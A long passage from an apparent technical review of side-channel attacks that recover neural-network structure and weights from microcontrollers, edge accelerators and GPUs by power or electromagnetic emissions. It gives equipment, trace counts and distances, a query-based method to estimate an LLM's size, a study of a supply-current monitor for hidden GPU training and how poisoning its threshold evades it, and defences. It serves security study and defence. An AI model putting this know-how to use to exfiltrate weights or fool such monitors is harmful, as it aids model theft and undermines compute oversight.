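Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated bit counts. For the eight-layer network, noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised the number of traces needed from 5,000 to about 200,000. At 8 bits, the attack needed about 400,000, and at 16 bits it failed with 800,000.

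Real recordings are much noisier. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated the attack from *BarraCUDA* with 12.24 million traces and adjusted the noise until the results were consistent with the published ones. This required noise with a standard deviation of 850 bits. The simulated attack then exactly recovered 85.8% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.4% of the 288 in the second. As in the original experiment, the weights and inputs were random, and the program used the true values of all earlier weights at each step.

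The researchers repeated the test under more realistic conditions, with a trained EfficientNet-B0, suitable photos and no help with earlier weights. The attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second's.

A rough calculation shows that the noise makes it hard to tell the correct weight from neighbouring values. The number of bits set in a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2, so noise of 850 bits reduces the correlation for the correct weight to about 0.0024. With 12.24 million traces, chance correlations are around 0.0003, so the correct weight still stands out from unrelated guesses. But a neighbouring value predicts nearly the same signal, so its correlation might be 0.00238, and the noise easily hides that difference.

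The cause of the drop from 85.8% to 33.9% is unclear because the researchers changed the weights, the inputs and the treatment of earlier errors together. Their measure also counts a weight as wrong if only its last digit is wrong, so many of the other 66.1% of weights in the first layer may be close approximations. But such a low score in the second layer makes it unlikely that the attack could continue through the whole network. Qaiss and colleagues believe that copying a full network will require new methods, not just more traces or better equipment.

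### Practising on a chip with known weights

*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered a weight exactly, using profiling instead of correlation analysis. The researchers measured the power consumption, rather than the electromagnetic field, of a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a small network. The network used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are harder to recover exactly than 16-bit ones because they have many more digits.

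The researchers first recorded 50,000 traces with known, randomly chosen weights and learned the typical signal for each possible number of 1 bits in a product. They then attacked a weight of 1.43 in three stages. The first stage tested values between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.0001, using only the leading digits of the product. The second searched around the six best results in steps of 0.000001. The third tested individual 32-bit numbers near the best remaining value, along with those numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two. The attack found the exact weight in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in all 100 with 263.

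The strongest false candidates were a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the true weight, because these have the same digits and differ only in the exponent. Qaiss and colleagues found the same difficulty for the first weight in each kernel, where the most convincing candidate with a wrong exponent changed the number of set bits by at most one for at least about 98% of inputs. Correlation analysis ignores a constant difference, so it can barely tell such candidates apart. A profile records the signal strength for each number of set bits, so even a constant one-bit difference provides evidence.

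The experiment avoided most of the problems that arise deeper in a network. Fillo and colleagues attacked only the first weight of the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input and there is no earlier sum to add the product to, which could lose it to rounding. The chip ran at only 7.37 MHz and carried out each multiplication as a long series of simpler instructions. The researchers also used the same board for profiling and for the attack, which can make profiling look more reliable than it is. The experiment shows that exact recovery is possible when the signal is clear, but it provides little evidence about whether the hundreds of thousands of other weights in a typical network can be recovered.

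### Reading whether neurons are on or off

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) describes another approach, which uses the electromagnetic signal only to tell whether a neuron is on or off and calculates the weights from that. This avoids measuring the faint effect of individual bits. The researchers copied a large perceptron and a shortened MobileNet from a Cortex-M7 microcontroller.

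A neuron with a ReLU function is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when it is negative. The attacker finds one input that turns the neuron on and another that turns it off, then tries the input halfway between them. This midpoint replaces whichever of the two inputs gave the same result. Each repetition halves the distance between the two inputs, until the attacker has an input for which the sum is almost exactly zero.

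Each input that makes a neuron's sum zero gives an equation for its weights. Suppose a neuron has two weights and a bias, and its sum is zero for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2). Then w₁ + b = 0 and 2w₂ + b = 0. One solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −2, and any multiple of it is also a solution. A positive multiple only scales the neuron's output, and the next layer's weights can compensate. A negative multiple would turn the neuron on where it should be off, and off where it should be on. To rule this out, the attacker tries both signs and keeps the one for which the next layer's equations are consistent.

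The attacker can read the neurons' states without a practice device, but must know the network's structure. A program sorts the traces by similarity into two groups, one for each state, and the attacker can work out later which group is which.

Some neurons hardly ever change state. If a neuron is always off, the copy can output zero in its place. If it is always on, its ReLU has no effect, so the attacker can combine its equation with those of the next layer and solve them together. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so Coqueret and colleagues trained that layer of the copy to reproduce the victim's outputs.

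Mathematicians and cryptographers had already used similar equations to copy networks from their outputs alone, without a side channel. Coqueret and colleagues explain that such methods struggle with pooling layers. Max pooling can discard a neuron's output, so the neuron can switch on or off without changing the network's final output, but the switch is still detectable in the electromagnetic signal.

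This method avoids much of the difficulty that Qaiss and colleagues describe, because the attacker needs only one yes-or-no answer per measurement and can choose inputs close to the point where that answer changes. But it takes many inferences. A neuron in the first layer of the large perceptron has 3,072 inputs, so it needs about 3,000 equations. If each equation takes 20 halvings, the attacker has to run the network about 60,000 times for that neuron.

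The method also hasn't been shown to work on networks that are both large and complex. It was tested on the perceptron, which has 1.7 million parameters but only fully connected layers, and on the shortened MobileNet, which has convolutions and pooling but only 5,234 parameters. Both ran on a microcontroller, which computes one ReLU after another. A GPU computes many at once, so an attacker would first have to find a way to separate their signals.

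## What equipment and physical access does each attack need?

Attackers can sometimes recover a network's structure from a recording of a single batch, made with a three-dollar sensor on a power cable or an antenna across the room. To recover more than an isolated weight, they have so far had to hold a probe close to the chip and run the network thousands or millions of times. The table compares the main attacks.

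| Attack and target | Sensor | Distance | What the attacker opens or removes | Traces of the victim | Practice device | Inputs | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues: two microcontrollers | Probe, oscilloscope | At the chip | Chip package | About 1,000 to 50,000 | No | Known | Structure and weights of small networks |
| Joud and colleagues (2022): Cortex-M7 microcontroller | Probe, oscilloscope | At the chip | Chip package stays closed | 150,000 for one weight | Yes, identical | Known | Weights, if the structure is known |
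| Kurian and colleagues: Edge TPU | Probe, oscilloscope | At the chip | Fan and heat sink | 1, plus about 5,500 templates per layer | The victim's own device | Size known | Structure, except some connections |
| Chmielewski and Weissbart: Jetson Nano | Probe, oscilloscope | At the chip | Heat sink | A few dozen | Yes, for reference timings | Size known | Layers, activation functions, rough neuron counts |
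| *BarraCUDA*: two Jetson boards | Probe, oscilloscope | At the chip or beside it | Heat sink | Up to 20 million | Yes, identical | Known for 16-bit weights, chosen for 8-bit | Weights from one or two layers |
| *Kraken*, close range: Jetson Orin Nano | Probe, oscilloscope | At the chip | Heat sink | 100,000 or 300,000 per weight on average | Yes | Chosen | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Maia and colleagues: desktop GPUs | Magnetic sensor | Millimetres from the power cable | Computer case | 1 | Yes, ideally the same model | Size and batch size known | Structure |
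| Xiao and colleagues: desktop GPUs | Radio, antenna | 1 m in most tests, up to 6 m | Nothing | 1 | Yes, ideally the same model | No knowledge needed | Structure |
| *Kraken*, long range: RTX 4090 | Radio, antenna | 1 m, through glass | Nothing | 2 million | Not specified | Known | One of three weights, with seven others known |

The papers use "non-invasive" loosely. *CSI NN* assumes a non-invasive attacker, although the researchers opened the chip packages before their experiments. Maia and colleagues also call their attacker non-invasive, but the graphics card power cable they measure normally runs inside the computer's case. Of the attacks in the table, only those that use an antenna leave the machine untouched.

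### Sensors, probes and radios

Maia and colleagues used the cheapest instrument, a small induction sensor placed beside the power cable. It samples at roughly the rate of digital audio, which is fast enough to record slow changes in the supply current.

To follow single operations, an attacker holds a tiny coil over the chip. A smaller coil picks up less interference from the rest of the chip but produces a weaker voltage. An amplifier strengthens this voltage so that the oscilloscope's own noise doesn't drown it out. The oscilloscope must also sample fast enough to separate events about a nanosecond apart.

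Whether an attack works can depend on the choice of probe coil. In *BarraCUDA*, the first probe detected no GPU signal on the surface of the Jetson Orin Nano's chip, though it picked up the GPU's activity beside some nearby capacitors. A different probe, sensitive to higher frequencies, found usable signals over the chip as well. Finding no leak with one probe is therefore weak evidence that a chip is safe.

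At a distance, a coil this small receives almost nothing, so the attacker uses an antenna and a software-defined radio. The radio records only a narrow frequency band, which removes most of the noise. But the attacker has to know which band carries the information, and the GPU's clock speed doesn't always indicate the right one. When Horvath and colleagues gave an RTX 4090 more work, the core clock shown in its monitoring software rose from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz. They found almost no signal at the new frequency, but the signal at the old one still leaked information about the weights.

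### How fast the instrument has to sample

To record a signal correctly, an instrument must take at least twice as many samples a second as the highest frequency of interest. If it samples more slowly, a fast oscillation looks like a slow one. For example, a 920 MHz signal sampled a billion times a second would look the same as an 80 MHz signal.

The frequency of interest can be much lower than the chip's clock frequency. Chmielewski and Weissbart took a billion samples a second, too few to record the clock of their GPU, which ran at up to 900 MHz. They only wanted to time each layer, and even the shortest steps they timed took tens of microseconds.

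Recovering weights requires measuring how the signal changes within a single clock cycle. For a core running at 920 MHz, the Nyquist rule of two samples per cycle gives a minimum of 1.84 billion samples a second, but *BarraCUDA* found no leakage below 5 billion. This is probably because the current rises and falls sharply within each cycle, which produces frequencies well above that of the clock.

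They recorded at 10 billion samples a second and found that 20 billion gave no better results. *Kraken* used 20 billion, with a probe rated up to 3 GHz. Six billion, twice the probe's limit, would satisfy the rule, so a somewhat cheaper oscilloscope might have worked.

At these speeds an oscilloscope produces so much data that it usually records only a short window. The 400,000 samples that *BarraCUDA* needed for one layer on the Jetson Nano cover just 40 microseconds, so the recording has to start at the right moment. In many laboratory experiments, the victim's own software signals the start of an inference. Kurian and colleagues used such a signal together with a specialised device that recognises a pattern in the live emissions and then starts the oscilloscope. In *BarraCUDA*, the oscilloscope started when the emissions rose at the beginning of the first layer, so the attack doesn't need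 a signal from the victim's software.

A radio can sample more slowly because it first shifts the band down in frequency. For the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues recorded a band 2 MHz wide, centred on 2,565 MHz. After the shift, the band extends only 1 MHz either side of zero, so the radio needs 2 million samples a second instead of more than 5 billion. They used 4 million, and Xiao and colleagues used 8 million for a wider band. At 8 million samples a second, an inference that lasts 0.12 seconds produces about a million samples, compared with 2.4 billion at the oscilloscope's rate in *Kraken*. However, the radio recording loses detail within each microsecond.

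### Prices

The papers rarely give equipment costs. One exception is the 2021 paper by Maia and colleagues, which puts the induction sensor at $3. That price excludes the electronics that digitise the sensor's voltage and the graphics card on which the attacker practises, so the whole attack costs considerably more.

In December 2024, Dark Reading put the cost of the equipment for the Edge TPU attack at "many thousands of dollars". The equipment included a probe station with a motorised table, a sensitive probe, an oscilloscope and the pattern detector. Kurian told Dark Reading that a competing company could carry out such an attack, even if an individual hacker would find it difficult and expensive.

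Horvath and colleagues give no prices, but they say that the oscilloscopes needed to sample signals above 2 GHz directly are very expensive. A radio costs more than the three-dollar sensor but is small enough to carry.

Every attack that recovered a substantial number of weights used an oscilloscope and a probe close to the device. However, attacks with expensive equipment don't always recover weights. The Edge TPU attack used some of the most elaborate instruments in the table and recovered only structure, though more completely than the attack with the cheap sensor did.

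### From owning the device to sitting next door

In most of the attacks on microcontrollers, accelerators and edge GPUs, the attacker can buy the product, take it apart and run it for as long as necessary. For example, Horvath and colleagues removed the heat sink from a Jetson Nano, cooled the board with an external fan, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions for ten days.

The Jetson Orin Nano is easier to probe than many chips because no metal lid covers its silicon, so the attacker doesn't have to dissolve the package with chemicals. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and *Kraken* used an infrared photograph to find the GPU's 16 multiprocessors (groups of cores), of which 8 were active. All eight leaked weights, but a single multiprocessor didn't necessarily leak every weight. An attacker may have to move the probe and repeat the measurements, which increases the total number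 of traces.

Owning the hardware doesn't always give the attacker enough control. Kurian and colleagues say their attack needs no administrator privileges, but they installed an operating system on a developer board and ran thousands of their own networks on it. A finished product might not allow either step. Close measurements are also riskier on a desktop card than on a Jetson board. Horvath and colleagues warn in *Kraken* that removing the cooler of an RTX 4090 could damage the card or make it shut down. A large GPU also has many more multiprocessors, so an attacker might need to record with several probes at once.

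The attack on the power cable needs only brief physical access. The attacker opens the case, places the sensor and submits one batch of images, without running any code on the machine. One possible attacker Maia and colleagues consider is a customer who runs a supplier's network on their own servers and can open the computer, but isn't supposed to see the network's design.

Brief contact might also be enough, in principle, to get weights from a simple microcontroller. One of the networks in *CSI NN* took 9.8 milliseconds per inference, so 2,000 inferences would take about 20 seconds. But the researchers had already opened the chip's package, which requires a laboratory and longer access to the device.

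An attacker in the same room can recover a network's structure without touching the device. The attack by Xiao and colleagues doesn't require the attacker to submit inputs, but the victim's GPU has to be processing a large batch during the recording. Horvath and colleagues' experiment on extracting weights from 1 metre away, through glass, is much further from a practical attack. It used 2 million traces, which would take 23 days to collect at one inference a second. Distance also makes this attack harder, and they got better results with only 1 million traces at 25 cm without glass.

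Published attacks from the next room have recovered a network's structure but not its weights. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as a maintenance worker and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office. In their test, the antenna was in a backpack on the other side of a concrete wall. A real intruder would also have to be there at the right time and, for the best results, know the graphics card model in advance.

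### Preparation and analysis

The time an attacker spends near the victim can be a small part of the total effort. The table compares the work four of the attacks require before, during and after recording.

| Attack | Preparation | Recording the victim | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cable | Run and label 500 networks on a similar GPU, then train the classifiers | One batch | Automatic |
| Radio, structure | Log the memory activity of 2,300 networks, record and label 260 more by radio, then train the program | About 0.12 seconds | Automatic |
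| Edge TPU | Find the best probe position | One trace | 3 hours per layer, mostly to make templates |
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | Disassemble the code and find the leaks on an identical board | 10 days | 1 to 2 days of alignment, then 6 minutes per weight |

The radio attack has the largest training set. For each of the five cards, Xiao and colleagues logged 23,000 inferences and recorded another 2,600 by radio, ten for each network. At 0.12 seconds per inference, the radio recordings for each card contain only about five minutes of signal. Once trained, the program can read any number of networks on that type of card, so the method suits an attacker with many similar targets.

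The Edge TPU attack needs much less preparation, but the attacker has to make new templates for every victim. Kurian and colleagues assume the attacker makes them on the victim's own device, which means keeping the device for the full three hours per layer. If a second board of the same type has similar enough emissions, the attacker could make the templates on that board and need the victim's device only for a single recording.

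Recovering weights from a GPU takes a lot of time and storage. The 20 million traces in *BarraCUDA* took ten days to record, or about 0.04 seconds each. Each trace contains only 40 microseconds of signal, about 13 minutes in total, so most of the ten days presumably went on running the network and transferring data. At one byte per sample, the traces would fill about 8 terabytes.

Aligning the traces took two methods. The first stretches and compresses each trace until all of its features match a reference. This took a lot of computing and weakened the leakage, so it was used only to find the moments at which weights leak. The attack itself used the original recordings, shifting each one as a whole to line up the relevant part. Attacks that read structure from a single trace do not need this alignment.

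The final calculations are also slow. Horvath and colleagues wrote a correlation program that runs on a consumer graphics card, and it was usually about ten times as fast as an existing program on a conventional processor. But processing the 9,564 parameters in their summary would take one such card about 40 days.

Expert time is the hardest requirement to estimate. *BarraCUDA* had to use disassembled code to work out the order in which a GPU adds its products. That order can change with the type of layer, the number format and the hardware, so some of the work has to be repeated for each new target. The Edge TPU attack avoids most of this work but needs thousands of extra recordings.

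## What does a recovered structure allow, and do large models in data centres leak it?

A recovered structure helps an attacker fool the original network, and an attacker needs it before trying to extract the weights. The structure alone doesn't reproduce the network, because the attacker still has to train the copy. Nobody appears to have published an attack that reads a large language model's structure from the emissions of data-centre GPUs. Querying such a model's public interface is so far a better-tested way to learn its structure, though it is expensive and imprecise.

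### Fooling the original with a copy

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues give the example of stickers on a road sign that cause a self-driving car to accelerate when it should stop. An attacker needs the victim network's weights to calculate such changes directly. Without them, the attacker can train a separate network for the same task, called a *surrogate*, and calculate changes on it that may also fool the victim.

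Xiao and colleagues used a simple method that changes the image in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image and J is the surrogate's error. The gradient ∇J shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. Every pixel then changes by the same amount, ε = 0.03, which is about 8 of 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The researchers attacked five classifiers, using 10,000 test photos from each of two public collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each victim, they tried surrogates with all five structures and one with the structure ModelSpy had recovered from the GPU's emissions. The table shows how often the images fooled the victim on CIFAR-10.

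| Victim | Recovered structure | Exact structure | "Ensemble" | Best wrong structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 47% | 17% | 17% (VGG) |
| VGG | 49% | 49% | 31% | 40% (ResNet-101) |
| ResNet-34 | 64% | 68% | 42% | 60% (ResNet-101) |
| ResNet-101 | 56% | 58% | 41% | 56% (ResNet-34) |
| Vision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 24% | 20% (AlexNet or VGG) |

The paper reports that the recovered structures beat the ensemble by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100. The printed values give slightly different gains, 23.4 and 20.2 points, apparently because of rounding. All ten ensemble values equal the plain average of the values for the five single-structure surrogates, truncated to two decimals. Without truncation, the gains are 22.9 and 19.7 points, within 0.1 of the reported figures.

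This also suggests that the "ensemble" isn't a standard ensemble attack, which would calculate one set of changes to fool several surrogates at once. A plain average gives the expected result for an attacker who picks one of the five structures at random, and so picks the right one a fifth of the time. Compared with only the four wrong structures, the recovered structure raises the success rate by about 29 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. But a sensible attacker wouldn't pick at random, and one who always used VGG would succeed 37% of the time on CIFAR-10, which reduces the gain to 18 points. A true ensemble might reduce it further.

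Much of the benefit comes from knowing the victim's architecture family. Adversarial examples made with a ResNet-34 surrogate fooled ResNet-101 as often as those made with the recovered structure, whereas none of the wrong structures worked well against AlexNet or the Vision Transformer. An attack that only picks the victim from a list of published networks would therefore give most of the same benefit.

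Maia and colleagues had run a similar test with structures recovered from the power cable. They changed each image in many small steps instead of one, by at most 0.031 per pixel in total, and made 5,000 attempts for each pair of networks on CIFAR-10.

| Victim | Recovered structure (average of four cards) | Exact structure | Best wrong structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 97.2% (ResNet-34) |
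| ResNet-34 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 90.7% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-101 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) |
| VGG-11 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 54.0% (ResNet-101) |
| VGG-16 | 69.5% | 74.3% | 86.6% (ResNet-18) |
| AlexNet | 61.1% | 62.7% | 40.0% (VGG-11) |

The recovered structures again worked about as well as the exact ones. But the exact structure isn't always the best surrogate, since VGG-16 was easier to fool using ResNet-18 than using another VGG-16.

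The best evidence that structure matters for unusual designs comes from a smaller test by Maia and colleagues. They downloaded four little-used networks that recognise handwritten digits, none of which had appeared in their training data. Against one of the two convolutional networks, attacks using a surrogate with the recovered structure succeeded 87.8% of the time, while those using surrogates with the other three structures succeeded at most 23.9% of the time. Against one of the fully connected networks, however, a surrogate with the other fully connected network's structure did almost as well as one with the recovered structure, succeeding 97.5% of the time compared with 99.9%.

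All of these tests used public image collections, so the attacker had plenty of suitable training data. An attacker without such data would train a worse surrogate, even with the right structure. Xiao and colleagues also expect a known structure to help with membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but they tested only adversarial images.

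### What the structure is worth to a thief

Maia and colleagues argue that companies spend a lot of time and energy finding good structures, and that some charge customers for each query. A thief could avoid both the search and the fees by training a copy. They retrained two recovered networks on ImageNet. The copy of ResNet-18 classified 64.6% of images correctly, against 64.1% for the original, and the copy of ResNet-50 classified 61.8% correctly, against 62.6%.

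Both copies needed the original's labelled photos and the computing power to train on them. These can cost far more than the design. Horvath and colleagues say that training a network can cost up to tens of millions of dollars and that many datasets are proprietary.

Many products also use a published structure. A company might train ResNet-50 on its own photos, in which case the structure has little commercial value and the weights are the secret. Apart from the four networks that recognise digits, every network attacked in the tests above was a well-known published design or a close variant of one.

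Knowing the structure is usually considered necessary for extracting the weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the number, types and sizes of the layers and how they connect. The attacker needs these details to set up the same network on the practice device. The layer sizes also determine which input the chip multiplies by which weight, which the attacker must know to predict any partial sums.

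The attacker therefore needs the structure, but it may not be valuable. If the victim uses a published design, the attacker only has to recognise it. Weight extraction from GPUs has so far stopped after one or two layers, so knowing the structure doesn't yet let the attacker copy the whole model.

Copying only a few layers could still be useful. The early layers of an image classifier detect general features such as edges, so an attacker could keep the copied weights fixed and train only the remaining layers. That would probably take less data than training the whole network.

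### From one graphics card to a data centre

The evidence on language models comes from single machines. Xiao and colleagues recorded a consumer GPU running BERT, and the trace shows attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, alternating with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. They also show traces labelled "ChatGPT" and "Llama" and say that ModelSpy could be extended to such models, but they give accuracy figures only for BERT variants. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so the trace with that label presumably comes from a smaller, openly available model.

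In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues describe an attack that first identifies a language model's structure from the radio signal and then extracts its weights. In their test on a Llama model, they assumed that the attacker already knew the model's structure.

These models are small enough to fit on one card. The cards in the ModelSpy experiments had 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, 16 gigabytes can hold at most 8 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 15 of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes each.

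Xiao and colleagues describe an insider at a start-up who steals the structure of a model on a production server, but their tests on desktop computers don't show that this would work.

A server rack contains many GPUs of the same type, which emit at similar frequencies. If an antenna is equally far from eight GPUs that emit equally strongly and run unrelated work, only an eighth of the power it receives from them comes from the target, and the rest is noise. A sensor on one GPU's power cable would avoid most of this interference, but the attacker would have to open the server.

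Splitting a model across GPUs can make the attack harder or easier. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a different group of layers, and the GPUs may process different requests at the same time, so their signals overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals, but leave this to future work. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs divide up each layer and process their parts simultaneously. Their signals should then rise and fall together, which might make the layer boundaries clearer, but the attacker would have to know how many GPUs share the work to estimate a layer's size.

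Requests from many users also complicate the timing. A server usually processes several requests together, adding new ones as others finish, so the time a layer takes can change from moment to moment. ModelSpy learned its timings from only five batch sizes.

The repetition in a language model's computation could still help an attacker. A model with 80 blocks that writes a 500-token reply runs a block 40,000 times, and in many designs all the blocks have the same structure. An attacker could average over these repetitions and would need to recover only a few numbers, such as the number of blocks, their width and the number of attention heads. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this advantage outweighs the interference.

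Physical access is also harder to get in a data centre. After Horvath and colleagues reported *BarraCUDA* to NVIDIA, the company advised users to prevent physical access to their devices. A data-centre operator can do this, but a manufacturer can't once it has sold a camera.

### Learning a model's size from its answers

An attacker can learn some of a data-centre model's structure without being near the hardware. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's public interface to estimate its number of layers, its number of weights and its *hidden dimension*, the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

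A model's hidden dimension, d, leaks through the scores it uses to choose the next token. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000, from a list of only d numbers. If d were 2, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two basic sets, however large the vocabulary. An attacker who collects the scores for enough prompts can find d by counting the basic sets needed to produce them.

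Earlier attacks collected the scores through an option that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Providers have since restricted that option, so Ellis and colleagues assumed an interface that reveals only the probability of the token the model picks. They sent each prompt repeatedly so that different tokens came up. Their prompts were strings of unrelated characters, including emoji and Braille, because no next token is clearly the most likely after such a string. They then compared the probabilities of the tokens that had appeared for every prompt they kept.

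To estimate the number of layers L, they measured how long the model took to start answering prompts of different lengths. For long prompts, they model this time as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the prompt. They find β and α by timing open models with known structures, then insert their estimate of d and solve for L.

The number of weights follows from d and L if the attacker assumes a typical layer design. For layers like those of Llama 3 8B, the total is roughly

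P ≈ 2 · V · d + 13 · L · d²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With d = 4,096, L = 32 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, this gives 8.03 billion, which matches the model's name. Errors carry over from one step to the next. The timing determines only the product of L and d, so if the estimate of d is 20% too high, L comes out about 17% too low and the second term of P 20% too high.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion weights, its estimates of the numbers of layers and weights were off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension. With an error of that size, the estimate for an 8-billion-weight model would be 4 or 12 billion.

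The attack also typically takes 400 billion tokens in total per model. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and a provider would probably notice the traffic. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves and did not attack a commercial service. Their timing formula depends on the software and hardware used to serve the model. It fitted most models they tested, but the Qwen 3.5 family needed a different slope.

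ModelSpy recovers a list of layers with their settings, which is far more detailed than the three rough numbers from the interface attack, but it needs an antenna within a few metres. The interface attack works from anywhere, and its estimate of the hidden dimension doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the model or how many other people are using it. Nobody has yet tested electromagnetic attacks on a model that is split across GPUs or serving many users at once.

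### Checking what a GPU is doing

The same kind of leakage could help inspectors if countries agreed to limit the training of AI models. An operator might declare that a GPU only answers users' requests, and an inspector would need to check that it isn't secretly training a model. Kimpson's November 2026 study was designed to test whether an H200's supply current would reveal such a false declaration.

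Because Kimpson's detector learned only from declared work, the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every trick the operator might use.

Kimpson clamped a coil around the GPU's auxiliary supply and took about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. A program summarised each five-second window of signal in 25 numbers and scored how unusual they were. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate set of declared-work recordings would exceed it. To avoid false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

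The operator in the study tried to hide training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running both side by side, varying the timing of the training steps, padding them, and limiting the GPU's power. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every method. In a continuous test, it caught 188 periods of hidden training that lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so those are weaker evidence of how quickly the detector reacts. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too little to estimate how often a busy GPU would cause false alarms.

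The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings entirely, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice. It was more dangerous to leave idle recordings out when fitting the detector but include them when setting the threshold. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and never raised an alarm.

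An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 340 windows that set the threshold was enough to hide one type of side-by-side training completely. The threshold is set so that 95% of the windows score below it, and 18 out of 358 is just over 5%, so the added windows push the threshold up into the range of scores for training.

Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running known training jobs to check that they set off the alarm. These tests have to resemble the training an operator might hide, because in the 90-second example the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed side-by-side training.

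An alarm also doesn't prove that the GPU was training a model. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Inspectors would have to investigate each alarm, as they do with anomalies at nuclear sites.

The experiment used one GPU and one model with 168 million weights, whereas a real operator might run many models on thousands of GPUs and would have to declare them all. The operator in the study also didn't adapt to the detector. In particular, Kimpson did not test a diluted form of LoRA training that had reduced detection to between 48% and 88% in an earlier study by Gargiulo and Kulp. They then added a second test, which restored detection to at least 98%.

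Kimpson measured supply current, not the fields that a chip emits. The coil senses the magnetic field around the supply wires but has to enclose them, so the results don't show that an inspector could take the same measurements with an antenna outside the building. The set-up is closer to the power-cable attack by Maia and colleagues and samples about four times as fast as their sensor, so an operator might worry that an inspector's recordings would also reveal the structure of its models.

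## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A metal enclosure is the best defence against an antenna across the room, and it doesn't slow the network down. It does little against the device's owner, who can open the enclosure. To keep an owner from extracting the weights, a designer has to change the computation itself. The overhead of the more thoroughly tested methods ranges from about 10% more running time to about six times the chip area, and most of them leave the network's structure readable. Nobody appears to have tested shuffling or masking a network's computations on a GPU.

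### Shielding and distance

Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the long-range leak they found on the RTX 4090 without software changes, but they didn't test it. By a rough calculation, a shield that lets through 1% of the power would cut ModelSpy's range from 6 metres to about 60 cm, because the amplitude would fall to a tenth and far-field amplitude is inversely proportional to distance. A shield that lets through 0.01% would cut the range to about 6 cm. An attacker with a larger antenna could regain some of that distance.

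An ordinary computer case is a much worse shield. Zhan and colleagues could still detect the memory signal 3 metres from an all-metal case in many directions. Radio waves escape easily through a slot half a wavelength long, which is 3 cm at 5 GHz, so cooling vents need much smaller holes. Cables that leave the case can also carry the signal out unless the maker adds filters. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, shielding and filtering add bulk and cost but almost no delay, and are common in military and industrial equipment.

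A shield works only while it stays closed. The researchers who attacked embedded chips removed fans and heat sinks and dissolved chip packages, and they could have removed a metal lid too. Horvath and colleagues therefore consider shielding much harder to achieve against an attacker with unrestricted physical access.

Keeping people away from the device can also help, unless the attacker owns it. The longest range reported for reading a network from a GPU is "over 10 m", in the preliminary test with a dish antenna.

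### Jamming and dummy work

A defender can also try to mask the signal with interference. Xiao and colleagues tested this indirectly with their busy Wi-Fi access point. At 1 metre, it lowered ModelSpy's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points for layer types and 7.7 for hyperparameters, but the drop was much smaller at 2 metres.

The access point transmitted around 5.18 GHz, while the attacker's receiver was tuned to 5 GHz, so a jammer aimed at the receiver's frequency would probably interfere more with the attack. But the attacker could retune, because the GPU's signal extends from 5 to 6 GHz. Jamming that whole band would disrupt Wi-Fi, as Xiao and colleagues point out. It also wouldn't cover the signals other researchers recorded at 1.7 and 2.565 GHz.

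Chip designers can add noise closer to the source. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a design that disturbs the power signal with ring oscillators, small circuits that switch continuously. The oscillators use extra power, and an attacker can average out their noise over many traces. When noise dominates the trace, the number of traces needed for correlation analysis grows in proportion to the noise power, so making an attack ten times longer takes ten times as much noise power.

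Xiao and colleagues also suggest running dummy inferences on the GPU alongside real ones so that their signals overlap. They cite earlier work in which this weakened an electromagnetic attack, but they don't report trying it against ModelSpy. They warn that this defence can slow inference considerably. If the dummy network does as much work as the real one, a fully loaded GPU would handle only about half as many real requests. The dummy network also has to vary, since an attacker could learn the signal of a fixed one and subtract it.

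### Shuffling and random delays

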